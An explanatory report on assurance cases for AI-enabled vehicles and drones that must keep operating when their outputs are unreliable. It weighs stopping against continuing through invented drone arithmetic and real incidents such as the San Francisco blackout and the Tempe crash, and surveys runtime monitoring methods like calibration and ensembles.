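# Assurance cases for AI-enabled systems that must keep operating without a reliable answer

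## What an assurance case is, and when a system has no reliable answer

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety and a security case when it concerns attacks. The system's developers or operators write the case, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service.

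*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the owners of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In this newer style of regulation, the authority sets a goal instead of prescribing the precautions, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to show how the plant meets that goal.

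*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) identifies the explicit argument as the new part of an assurance case. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit reason why meeting them should be enough. Experience with earlier aircraft provides that reason, as long as new aircraft resemble old ones. For a system without a track record, somebody has to write the reasoning down. Whether assurance cases make systems safer is less certain than their spread suggests. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating is lacking, and that a case can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

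### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a medical service flies delivery drones over a town. The service and all the figures in this table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| The example drone | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Fleet | 40 drones over one town |
| Speed | 20 metres per second |
| Battery reserve | 8 minutes |
| People | 2 remote pilots, who need 60 seconds per request for help |
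| Sources of position | Satellite navigation, a camera, and inertial sensors (which track the drone's own movements) |
| Wrong position | 1 flight in 1,000 |
| Chance of injuring someone: immediate unplanned landing | 0.001 |
| Chance of injuring someone: flying on with a wrong position | 0.01 |
| Chance of injuring someone: landing by camera at a surveyed site | 0.0001 |

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the drone can reach a surveyed landing site on its battery reserve from every point on its routes." The evidence might be a battery test report showing that the reserve lasts 8 minutes and a route map showing that no point is more than 5 kilometres from a site (also an invented figure). The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 9.6 kilometres in 8 minutes, nearly twice the 5 kilometres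 it may need to cover.

The argument leaves out wind. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone makes only 10 metres per second over the ground, so its reserve carries it 4.8 kilometres and it comes down 200 metres short. The argument therefore also needs the claim that the headwind stays below about 9.5 metres per second. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls this a side claim and requires evidence for it like any other claim, perhaps wind records together with a rule that grounds the fleet in strong wind. If nobody justifies the side claim, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls it an assumption.

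Evidence can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether an item of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. If the testers used new batteries, they would have measured 8 minutes whether or not a two-year-old battery still lasts that long, so the report gives no evidence about the older half of the fleet. A specific reason for doubt like this is called a defeater.

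Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations dominate. The University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and the British firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). GSN is the more widely used, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of such diagrams. The table gives the GSN shapes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) and the CAE colours from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

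| Part | In the drone example | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drone can reach a site on its reserve | "Goal", a rectangle | "Claim", a blue oval |
| Argument | Compare the range with the longest distance | "Strategy", a parallelogram | "Argument", a green parallelogram |
| Evidence | Battery test report, route map | "Solution", a circle | "Evidence", a purple box |
| Assumption or side claim | The headwind stays below 9.5 metres per second | An oval with the letter A | An oval set apart by position and colour |

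Arrows in GSN run from a claim to its support, while arrows in CAE run from the support to the claim. Rushby finds a larger difference in emphasis. CAE users tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely more on the shape of the whole diagram. GSN also lets an author connect a claim directly to its support without a strategy in between. Rushby dislikes this because each reader may then supply a different reason for the missing step. In the drone's case, a reader who never sees the sum may never think of the wind. SCSC states explicitly that neither notation makes an argument true.

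### What a learned component changes

The battery calculation is conventional engineering that anyone can check, and the person who wrote it knew what it was for. Nobody can write a rule for what a given street looks like to the drone's camera from the air in every season and every light, so the developers collect images with known positions and adjust a model until its answers fit them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing a detailed specification with representative data. The developers then hope that the model will also do well on new images. A single high-definition frame consists of over six million numbers, so no set of tests comes close to covering the possible images.

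An unsafe system can meet a precise requirement. Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. It must detect a sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 20 metres per second, a car covers those 80 metres in four seconds. A detector that misses one frame in twenty at random does little harm, because the software that decides when to brake still has many other frames to use. But if the testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that completely misses one sign in twenty can also score about 95 per cent.

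Simple software can detect a cut cable because the signal stops. A detector that misreads a 30 mph sign as 60 mph still outputs a box and a label, in the same form as when it is right. Habli and colleagues raise a similar concern about large language models, which produce plausible false statements. A good average score therefore supports only part of the assurance case. The rest concerns the moments when the component has no usable answer, whether or not its output shows this.

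### Four ways of having no answer

A system is in a no-answer state whenever it has no output that its assurance case allows it to rely on. It can reach this state in four ways, which require different evidence.

A system may have no reliable answer because its model is uncertain or because the system has left its operating domain, meaning the conditions for which its designers built it and argued its safety. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a farm robot whose domain includes rain but excludes snow. Heavy rain turns to sleet and then snow, and the robot cannot tell when it left its domain. Uncertainty and being outside the domain often occur together, though a model can also produce high-confidence outputs in conditions it has never encountered.

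Sources may conflict. For example, satellite navigation may place a drone over a river while its camera places it over a railway station. The system can tell from the disagreement that at least one source is wrong, but not which one.

An attacker may compromise an input without any visible sign. For example, someone on the ground may spoof a satellite receiver by sending it false signals that look genuine. The assurance case should address who could have interfered with an input. Agreement between two sources provides little reassurance if the same attacker could reach both.

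A system may also need help and be unable to reach it, because the radio link is down or both pilots are busy with other drones. Hawkins and colleagues list a version of this among the ways a system ends up operating outside its domain. The system recognises the boundary but cannot hand over, because nobody is available or the transfer fails, and continuing on its own is the safest option left.

These problems tend to occur together. In another of their examples, severe weather blows a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base station. The drone is then both outside its domain and without help, and landing, which might be a natural precaution over fields, may be wrong over water. In the invented town, a single spoofing transmitter could cause more of these problems at once. It corrupts the satellite position, which then conflicts with the camera, and if every drone in range calls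 for a pilot at the same time, no pilot will be free for most of them.

A transmitter that makes every receiver over the town report a wrong position causes errors in all the drones at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the errors were independent and each drone had one on 1 flight in 1,000, the chance that two particular drones would both have one on a given pair of flights would be one in a million. With a shared transmitter, the chance is about the same as the chance that the transmitter is operating.

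### Systems that must keep operating

A factory press can stop when its sensors become unreliable. The line loses some output while a technician inspects the machine. Its safety case can rely on stopping, because nearly any doubt can be handled by cutting the power.

An aircraft in flight has no such state close at hand, since cutting its power can cause an accident. A car can stop in a live lane, but doing so is dangerous. Paterson and colleagues limit false stop-sign detections partly because a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind. A ship in a channel is still exposed to the current and other vessels after its engines stop. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that steers itself only where the channel is wide enough and otherwise passes control to its crew. Where the channel narrows, the software may not be able to steer safely, but handing control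 to an unprepared crew is also dangerous.

A satellite is the extreme case because it may be out of contact for long periods, such as during eclipses, and nobody can retrieve it. Its designers give it "safe modes", in which it keeps operating but does much less. It is limited to a small set of self-preserving behaviours, such as turning its solar panels to the sun, pointing its antenna at the ground and listening for commands.

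Whether a system must operate depends as much on its location as on the kind of system it is. A car can switch off without harm in a parking bay. A drone can stay on its launch pad, but once airborne it has 8 minutes of reserve in which to respond sensibly, and every option carries some risk.

### Two methods from York

Two methods from the University of York help developers build the case for such a system. Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which covers the learned component. It has six stages: fixing the scope, setting requirements for the model, and assuring the data, training, verification and deployment. The second stage turns the stop-sign requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The model must meet that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare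 and damage to the sign. Verification uses data kept apart from development, and the final stage includes monitoring in service, so that the wider system can switch to another component or mode when the model falls below its requirements. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues had conventional machine learning in mind, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system and that AMLAS must be used alongside a system-level method.

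SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which Hawkins and colleagues updated in July 2026, is such a method. Its eight stages run from defining the operating context, through hazards, requirements and design, to verification. SACE divides its top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. For the second claim, Stage 7 requires developers to show that the system recognises the edge of that context, enters and leaves it safely, and follows a strategy that minimises risk while outside. SACE supplies a reusable GSN pattern for this argument. Sometimes the strategy is only to get back inside, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again. A car in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so it needs a different strategy.

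Hawkins and colleagues expect time outside the domain to be short. They also limit SACE to work done before deployment and to a single autonomous system. It covers that system's interactions with others around it, but not the added problems of several systems working together. This leaves a gap for the invented service, whose 40 drones share two pilots and one satellite signal. Even a sound argument for each drone could leave out an event that disables them all.

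## Why stopping and continuing can both be unsafe

A drone over a town, a robotaxi at a dead traffic light and a ship in a narrowing channel have the same four options when they enter a no-answer state. They can stop, continue as normal, continue in a reduced mode (for example, more slowly or with fewer sensors), or ask a person. Whoever writes the assurance case has to compare all four, because each can hurt someone. The table gives an invented example of each way of having no answer.

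| Situation | Stop | Continue as normal | Continue in a reduced mode | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi meets traffic lights that have lost power | Blocks other drivers and ambulances, for minutes or hours | Hits a car or a pedestrian within seconds | Treats the junction as a four-way stop, which slows everyone and leaves some risk of a crash | Stands in the lane until somebody replies |
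| A drone's satellite receiver and camera disagree | Comes down on whoever is below, within a minute | Leaves its route and hits a building or a person, within minutes | Slows down and follows the camera, using up its 8 minutes of reserve | Flies another 1.2 kilometres during the pilot's 60 seconds |
| An attacker spoofs the drone's receiver | Comes down where the attacker may have wanted it | Goes where the attacker steers it | Ignores the satellites, and has no position if the camera fails too | The pilot may see the same false position on the screen |
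| A ship's software cannot steer a narrowing channel | Drifts onto a bank or into another vessel, within minutes | Runs aground at speed | Slows down, and answers the rudder less well | The crew do not reply, and the channel keeps narrowing |

Continuing mostly endangers people in the vehicle's path, within seconds or minutes. Stopping can cause harm more slowly and to people who never see the vehicle, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. Crash statistics capture the first kind of harm far better than the second.

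### Stopping: the San Francisco blackout

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis began to stall in the road. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the most detailed account and presents Waymo's figures alongside records from firefighters and 911 dispatchers.

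Between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo had 829 cars in the area of the outage. They stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, an average of nearly two per car. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo counts 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stoppages.

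*Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo posted in the days after the outage, gives the company's explanation. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would also ask a person to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same afternoon, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Asking for confirmation therefore left cars stopped in the road while they waited for a reply.

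The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, without incident according to the company. These crossings are weak evidence about what would have happened if the waiting cars had gone without confirmation. If all the crossings had been alike and independent, 7,000 without a crash would put the true crash rate below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing, with 95 per cent confidence (three divided by the number of trials, as a rule of thumb). But a car sent a request when its software was uncertain, so the crossings it made unaided were presumably easier, and a person had confirmed the others. Waymo has since given the fleet information about regional outages so that the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". That may well be right, but it moves the balance from stopping towards continuing, and an assurance case would need separate evidence for it.

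Some of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the robotaxis. SFMTA describes three emergencies that stalled cars obstructed:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking the way. They had to move it before the other units could get in.
- Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a stalled car stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
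- A fire crew set out for a building near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m., and a stalled car blocked a second unit that followed it. Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43, and one of them was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders that afternoon and evening, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city was receiving about 40 per cent more 911 calls than on an average day, so the calls to Waymo left dispatchers less time for other callers. Stalled cars also held up public transport in at least seven incidents, once for 41 minutes.

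Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Stopping a fleet can take hours, and the cars are still on the street in the meantime.

SFMTA says its staff could not cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage, and that people busy with the emergency did not record everything. The agency identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles that day, compared with six the Saturday before, and thinks it missed many. It does not report what happened to the patient whose ambulance was late. The delays are well documented, but nobody has published an estimate of the injury they caused. An assurance case would need one to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing to drive.

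### Continuing: a death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed as the car approached her.

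| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere, by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
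| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked throughout, and the software always had some label for the pedestrian, but no label was right for long. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out which way she was moving. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car did not slow down in response to the changing labels.

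Braking would have prevented the collision until a little more than two seconds before impact, when the car was about 42 metres from the pedestrian. The car needed that distance to stop within Uber's limits, which capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and restricted how fast the braking could build up. The software could still have stopped the car 2.5 seconds before impact, but it had just classed the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

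The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, before the car braked or swerved hard. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would do this for something that was not there. The software did not warn the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and for that case Uber had specified an audible alert and a gradual slowdown instead of the hardest braking available. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian.

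Uber's worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but the danger of being hit after braking needlessly also led Paterson and colleagues to limit false detections of stop signs. Uber's mistake was to rely on a person to handle the opposite danger, failing to brake when necessary, without making sure that the person was watching.

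The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. In Tempe, the system continued without a reliable answer, and this became fatal because the other option, asking a person, failed in the same few seconds.

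### Continuing: robotaxis in work zones

The software in the Tempe car was experimental, but Waymo's was carrying paying passengers on freeways when it made a related mistake. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and returned to the freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

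On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV acted because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

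The cars may have kept going because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failed to recognise the construction zone at all, according to the recall notice quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost of a news report. The quoted words do not identify the other hazards, but a sudden stop or swerve among cars doing 65 miles per hour is an obvious candidate. If so, the software was avoiding a real danger but gave it too much weight against the danger to the workers behind the cones.

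*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But most of those miles are ordinary ones, in which the software has a good answer. A car could have a low crash rate overall and still be dangerous on the few hundred metres of road where someone has moved the lanes.

California's DMV itself had to act before it had a full answer. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, defines an "imminent hazard" as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the department investigates. The department then restricted Waymo's whole fleet to a reduced mode. Waymo may still run driverless cars on surface streets, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it will keep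 testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. Driverless cars may return to the freeways when Waymo has shown that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Moving to a safe place

Pulling over, a compromise between stopping in the lane and driving on, can make an accident worse. In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a San Francisco robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

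After most minor collisions, a car should clear the lane so that it doesn't block the road. But before moving, it must reliably determine that the way is clear, including beneath the car. Cruise's car had to do this with the same sensors and software that had just misjudged the collision. In an assurance case, the claim "the car pulls over after a collision" therefore needs a side claim that nobody is in contact with the car. If the software cannot establish this, staying still is the better choice, even in a live lane.

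The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a less serious incident the following spring that shows a different problem. A Waymo car returning to its depot at about 9:30 p.m. pulled over beside a freeway on-ramp. Its only other route was the freeway, which the company then used only with a human driver aboard. The company called the spot safe because it was out of the traffic lane, in an area blocked off by cones. Other robotaxis and some human drivers followed the car into the closed road. Six Waymo cars got stuck, and the company needed about half an hour to clear them. The location may have been safe for a single car, but it was not safe for one that others would follow, and the developers could not have found that out by examining the car alone.

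### How the rules define a safe stop

Under California's rules, an automated vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop, and it covers only the risk of a crash. A car that is unlikely to be hit could therefore meet the definition while blocking a fire engine.

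The California DMV also has a separate term for a bad stop, "vehicle immobilization". It means a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the car, or a human driver, on the spot or remote, must drive it away. In the San Francisco blackout, this would cover at most a few dozen cases that needed retrieval, plus any in which a remote driver took control. It would leave out most of the 1,593 stoppages because those cars eventually drove on, even if some had stood in front of a bus for a long time first.

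The same document defines a safety case more broadly. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury "or exacerbating injury". The last phrase seems to cover a patient whose condition worsens in a delayed ambulance. If so, a manufacturer in California cannot base its safety case only on how rarely its stopped cars get hit.

The United Nations uses the term "mitigated risk condition". Its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are built around a safety case that the manufacturer must supply, and they are not yet in force as a binding regulation. The formal notice, dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The draft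 will become Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Those rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance that fills in some of the detail. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Examples of acceptable places include the nearest parking spot, a road off the highway, the shoulder and the lane itself. Allowing the lane makes sense, since a car with a failing steering motor may have no better choice. But it also makes "the vehicle always reaches a mitigated risk condition" a weak claim, because a robotaxi that came to a permanent stop in front of the ambulance in San Francisco could have satisfied it.

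In April 2026, SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation regulators use, proposed a change to the reporting guidance. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers have to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not that a vehicle reached one in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define "unsafe place", and conflicts with other road users during the stop are not reportable under this heading either. An authority that relied on these reports would therefore learn of a car that never managed to stop, but might not learn of one that stopped across the entrance to a fire station.

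The draft has a separate requirement against unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April Britain proposed guidance for it, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. The guidance covers ordinary driving, such as joining a freeway or waiting to turn, and allows normal interactions of this kind. It seems to be an open question whether a fallback stop in the lane counts as unreasonable disruption. Until that is settled, the writer of the assurance case has to state what makes a stopping place acceptable, and for whom, because meeting the definition does not establish that it is acceptable.

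### When halting is itself the failure

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that in defence and crisis management it is often better for a system to carry on in a degraded state than to stop, because doing nothing can itself be a failure of the mission. It contrasts this with classical safety engineering, in which a system halts when it meets conditions outside those for which its developers have validated it. Many civilian systems can work that way. The paper concludes that a defence system must be able to adjust, during operation, the level of risk it accepts, and that its architecture must provide for different modes before, during and after a mission.

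Stopping can clearly be unsafe. A reconnaissance drone that lands whenever its position is in doubt is of little use against an opponent who can create that doubt at will. An attacker who knows that a system stops whenever its information conflicts can stop it by causing a conflict, without having to mislead it. A medical drone has the same weakness, though fewer people would want to exploit it.

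Adjusting the accepted risk during operation is harder to accept. If the software or a commander can raise the limit in flight, the reviewer who approved the assurance case has in effect agreed to whatever the limit becomes. A case for such a system would at least have to state who or what may change the limit, how far, and on what evidence. Sofia and colleagues raise the idea in a single paragraph, as a requirement for future designs, and offer no worked example or measurement.

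The strength of the argument also depends on the mission. A robotaxi ride across town matters far less than a life, so the robotaxis in San Francisco had no mission of their own that justified extra risk. But the blackout was a crisis, and the city needed the cars to keep moving long enough to get out of the way. SFMTA asks companies to plan for this because, after an earthquake, ruptured gas lines start fires and stalled vehicles could block evacuation routes. The reason to keep operating is then other people's mission. A company could reasonably plan to abandon the passenger's trip at once and still need its cars to drive for another five minutes.

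### The drone's break-even point

Suppose that the position of the invented delivery drone has become doubtful. Landing at once injures someone with probability 0.001, and flying on with a wrong position does so with probability 0.01. Assume for now that flying on with a correct position injures nobody, and write p for the chance that the position is wrong. The risk of flying on is then 0.01 × p, and the two options are equally dangerous when

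0.01 × p = 0.001, so p = 0.1.

Landing at once is the safer choice only if the chance of a wrong position exceeds 10 per cent.

| Chance that the position is wrong | Risk of flying on | Risk of landing at once | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the average over all flights) | 0.00001 | 0.001 | Fly on |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | Fly on |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 | Equal |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.001 | Land |

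On an average flight, landing is a hundred times as dangerous as flying on. A drone that landed at every slight sign that its position was wrong would do more harm than one that ignored such signs altogether. Landing becomes the safer choice only when the chance of a wrong position rises from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10, and how well a monitor can estimate that chance is a separate problem. A better fallback would lower this threshold. If the drone can reach a surveyed site and land there by camera, at a risk of 0.0001, this is safer than flying on once the chance of a wrong position exceeds 1 per cent.

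The threshold is a ratio of two estimates, and both are hard to make. Few drones have flown over towns with a wrong position, so the 0.01 might well be off by a factor of three. If the true figure is 0.03, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent, and if it is 0.0033, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. A single threshold for the whole route would also be wrong in places, because the risk of an immediate landing depends on the ground below. That risk might be 0.005 over a crowded market, which would put the threshold at 50 per cent, and 0.0001 over empty fields, which would put it at 1 per cent.

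So far the calculation counts only injuries to bystanders, but the drone is carrying medicine for a patient. Suppose that a failed delivery seriously harms the patient with probability 0.002 (another invented figure), and that a drone with a wrong position never arrives. The expected harm from landing at once is now 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. The expected harm from flying on is (0.01 + 0.002) × p, so the threshold rises to 0.003 / 0.012, or 25 per cent. The people under the route might object, because they get nothing from the flight and nobody asked them, whereas the patient stands to benefit. If the operator counts an injury to a bystander as twice as bad as harm to the patient, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent. No test can show which weighting is right. The assurance case should state the weighting, because otherwise whoever sets the threshold in the software will have chosen one without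 telling anybody.

The calculation also considers each drone separately. Suppose one transmitter puts the positions of all 40 drones in doubt together, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they are all wrong. By the table, each drone should fly on, and this gives fewer expected injuries across the fleet, 0.02 against 0.04 if they all land. But the chance that two or more people get hurt is about four times as high if all 40 fly on, about 1 in 330 compared with 1 in 1,300 if they all land, because the positions would all be wrong at once. An operator or regulator who is particularly concerned about accidents with several victims might reasonably choose to land the drones, even though the expected number of injuries is higher.

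Landing also becomes riskier when many drones do it at the same time, and the figure of 0.001 leaves this out because it describes one isolated landing. Drivers can go round a single drone in a road until a technician collects it, but if 40 come down within a minute, some will be in front of ambulances, and the hospital will lose all its deliveries together. Waymo had the same problem: its checks had coped with smaller outages, and the backlog formed only when hundreds of cars needed them in the same few hours. The drone service would have to work out how many drones can land at once before 0.001 stops being a fair estimate, and stagger the landings or spread them over more sites beyond that number.

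## Recognising that an answer is unreliable

The hypothetical drone should land at once only if the chance that its estimated position is wrong exceeds 10 per cent, so a separate check on board has to estimate that chance during the flight. Engineers call such a check a monitor. It runs while the system operates and determines whether the system may use the AI component's output.

A conventional monitor compares a measurement with a rule, such as a maximum height. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) say this is hard to do for a camera because usually only another neural network could read the same image, and a rule about the numbers inside a network would mean nothing to a safety engineer. Developers therefore rely on statistical signals, whose quality is limited by the data available before deployment.

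### Confidence scores

An image classifier usually gives a score between 0 and 1 with each answer, and engineers often read the score as the probability that the answer is right. They can do so only if the model is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the answers with 80 per cent confidence are right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) uses this standard definition. To calculate the calibration error, researchers usually group answers of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

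Suppose the drone's camera software gives a position with 95 per cent confidence. If the software is well calibrated, 5 per cent of such positions are wrong and the drone should fly on. If 25 per cent are wrong, it should land.

Older networks were typically overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that some newer image classifiers are underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2 per cent of images correctly, but its confidence scores were too low, giving a calibration error of 9.4 percentage points. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen using a separate set of labelled images, cut the error to 1.6 points.

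The correction works as long as new images resemble the ones used to choose the constant. The researchers also tested the classifiers on images with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. For another recent model, EVA, the corrected scores were worse calibrated than the uncorrected ones at the two most severe levels, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. The uncorrected scores were better calibrated partly because damage lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence, which happened to offset some of the model's initial underconfidence.

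Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them after realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Adding a small number of unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the data used to correct the models' confidence scores made single models' scores more reliable after the change, but often less reliable under normal conditions. A developer has to decide which conditions matter more, and the assurance case should record that decision.

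*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in language models, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. An average over both could therefore hide confidence scores that are far too high on the hard questions, where a warning matters most.

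A monitor also has no confidence score to check when the system produces no answer. According to *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring laser-based object detectors, a detector that overlooks an object may produce no candidate detection for it.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The spread is small if five networks' estimates of a drone's position are within a few metres of one another, but if the estimates are half a kilometre apart, most of them must be wrong.

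Disagreement among networks can reveal damage that a single network's confidence does not. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three networks outlined tumours in 271 artificially degraded brain scans. Under the most severe distortions, disagreement rose by 23 to 31 per cent, while a single network's confidence barely moved. As the damage grew, however, disagreement became a poorer guide to which parts of the scan were outlined wrongly.

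Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models after realistic changes, whichever correction they used. But that improvement may not be enough. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble classified 95.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, with a calibration error of 0.7 points. On heavily damaged images, its accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent and its calibration error rose to 20.6 points, although it still did better than the methods in the same test that used fewer computing resources.

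Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members make. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) (CAE is computer-aided engineering) explains that disagreement involves no comparison with the training data, so it signals an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond differently to it. Networks that have converged on similar solutions can agree closely on a wrong answer.

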